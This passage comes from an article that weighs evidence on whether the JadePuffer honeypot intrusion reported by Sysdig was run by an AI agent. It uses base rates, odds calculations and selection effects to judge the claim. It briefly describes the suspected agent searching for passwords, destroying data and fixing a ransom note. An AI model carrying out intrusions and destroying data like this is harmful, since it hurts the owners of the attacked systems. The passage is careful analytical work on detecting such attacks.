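The base rate is also different. Many visitors to a honeypot are simple programs that try something and leave. Very few visitors search a server for passwords, destroy data on another machine and then correct the ransom note. Among intruders who get that far, agents must be much more common than one in a million.

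The chance that a visitor showing a clue is an agent depends heavily on how common agents are. Suppose a clue is 100 times as likely to come from an agent as from any other attacker. If one visitor in a million is an agent, a visitor who shows the clue has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being one. If one in 20 is an agent, the odds start at 1 to 19 and rise to 100 to 19, a probability of about 84 percent.

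Nobody knows the real starting figure for an attack like JadePuffer. Sysdig's count of more than 100 agentic attackers doesn't help much to estimate it, because Clark and Morin didn't say how many other attackers the company had examined. The count may also depend on the same kinds of evidence that the calculation is meant to test.

The starting figure also differs between the rival explanations. Fixed scripts are extremely common on the internet, but hardly any would produce a record like this one. People with coding assistants are probably a much larger share of the intruders who could carry out such an attack, so ruling out a script does little to rule out a person with an assistant.

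Several clues together can make a strong case, but investigators shouldn't treat clues that may share a cause, such as explanatory comments and neatly separated output, as independent evidence. A quick repair adds more because it also depends on what happened between two payloads, not just on who or what wrote them.

A single case can also be a false alarm. A company that watches many honeypots will publish the attack that looks most like an agent's work, and among enough attacks by people and scripts, some will look that way by chance. Chance is unlikely to explain hundreds of payloads that fit together, but it could more easily explain a few striking details. Sysdig hasn't published a comparison with human attackers, which would show how often their attacks look like an agent's by chance.
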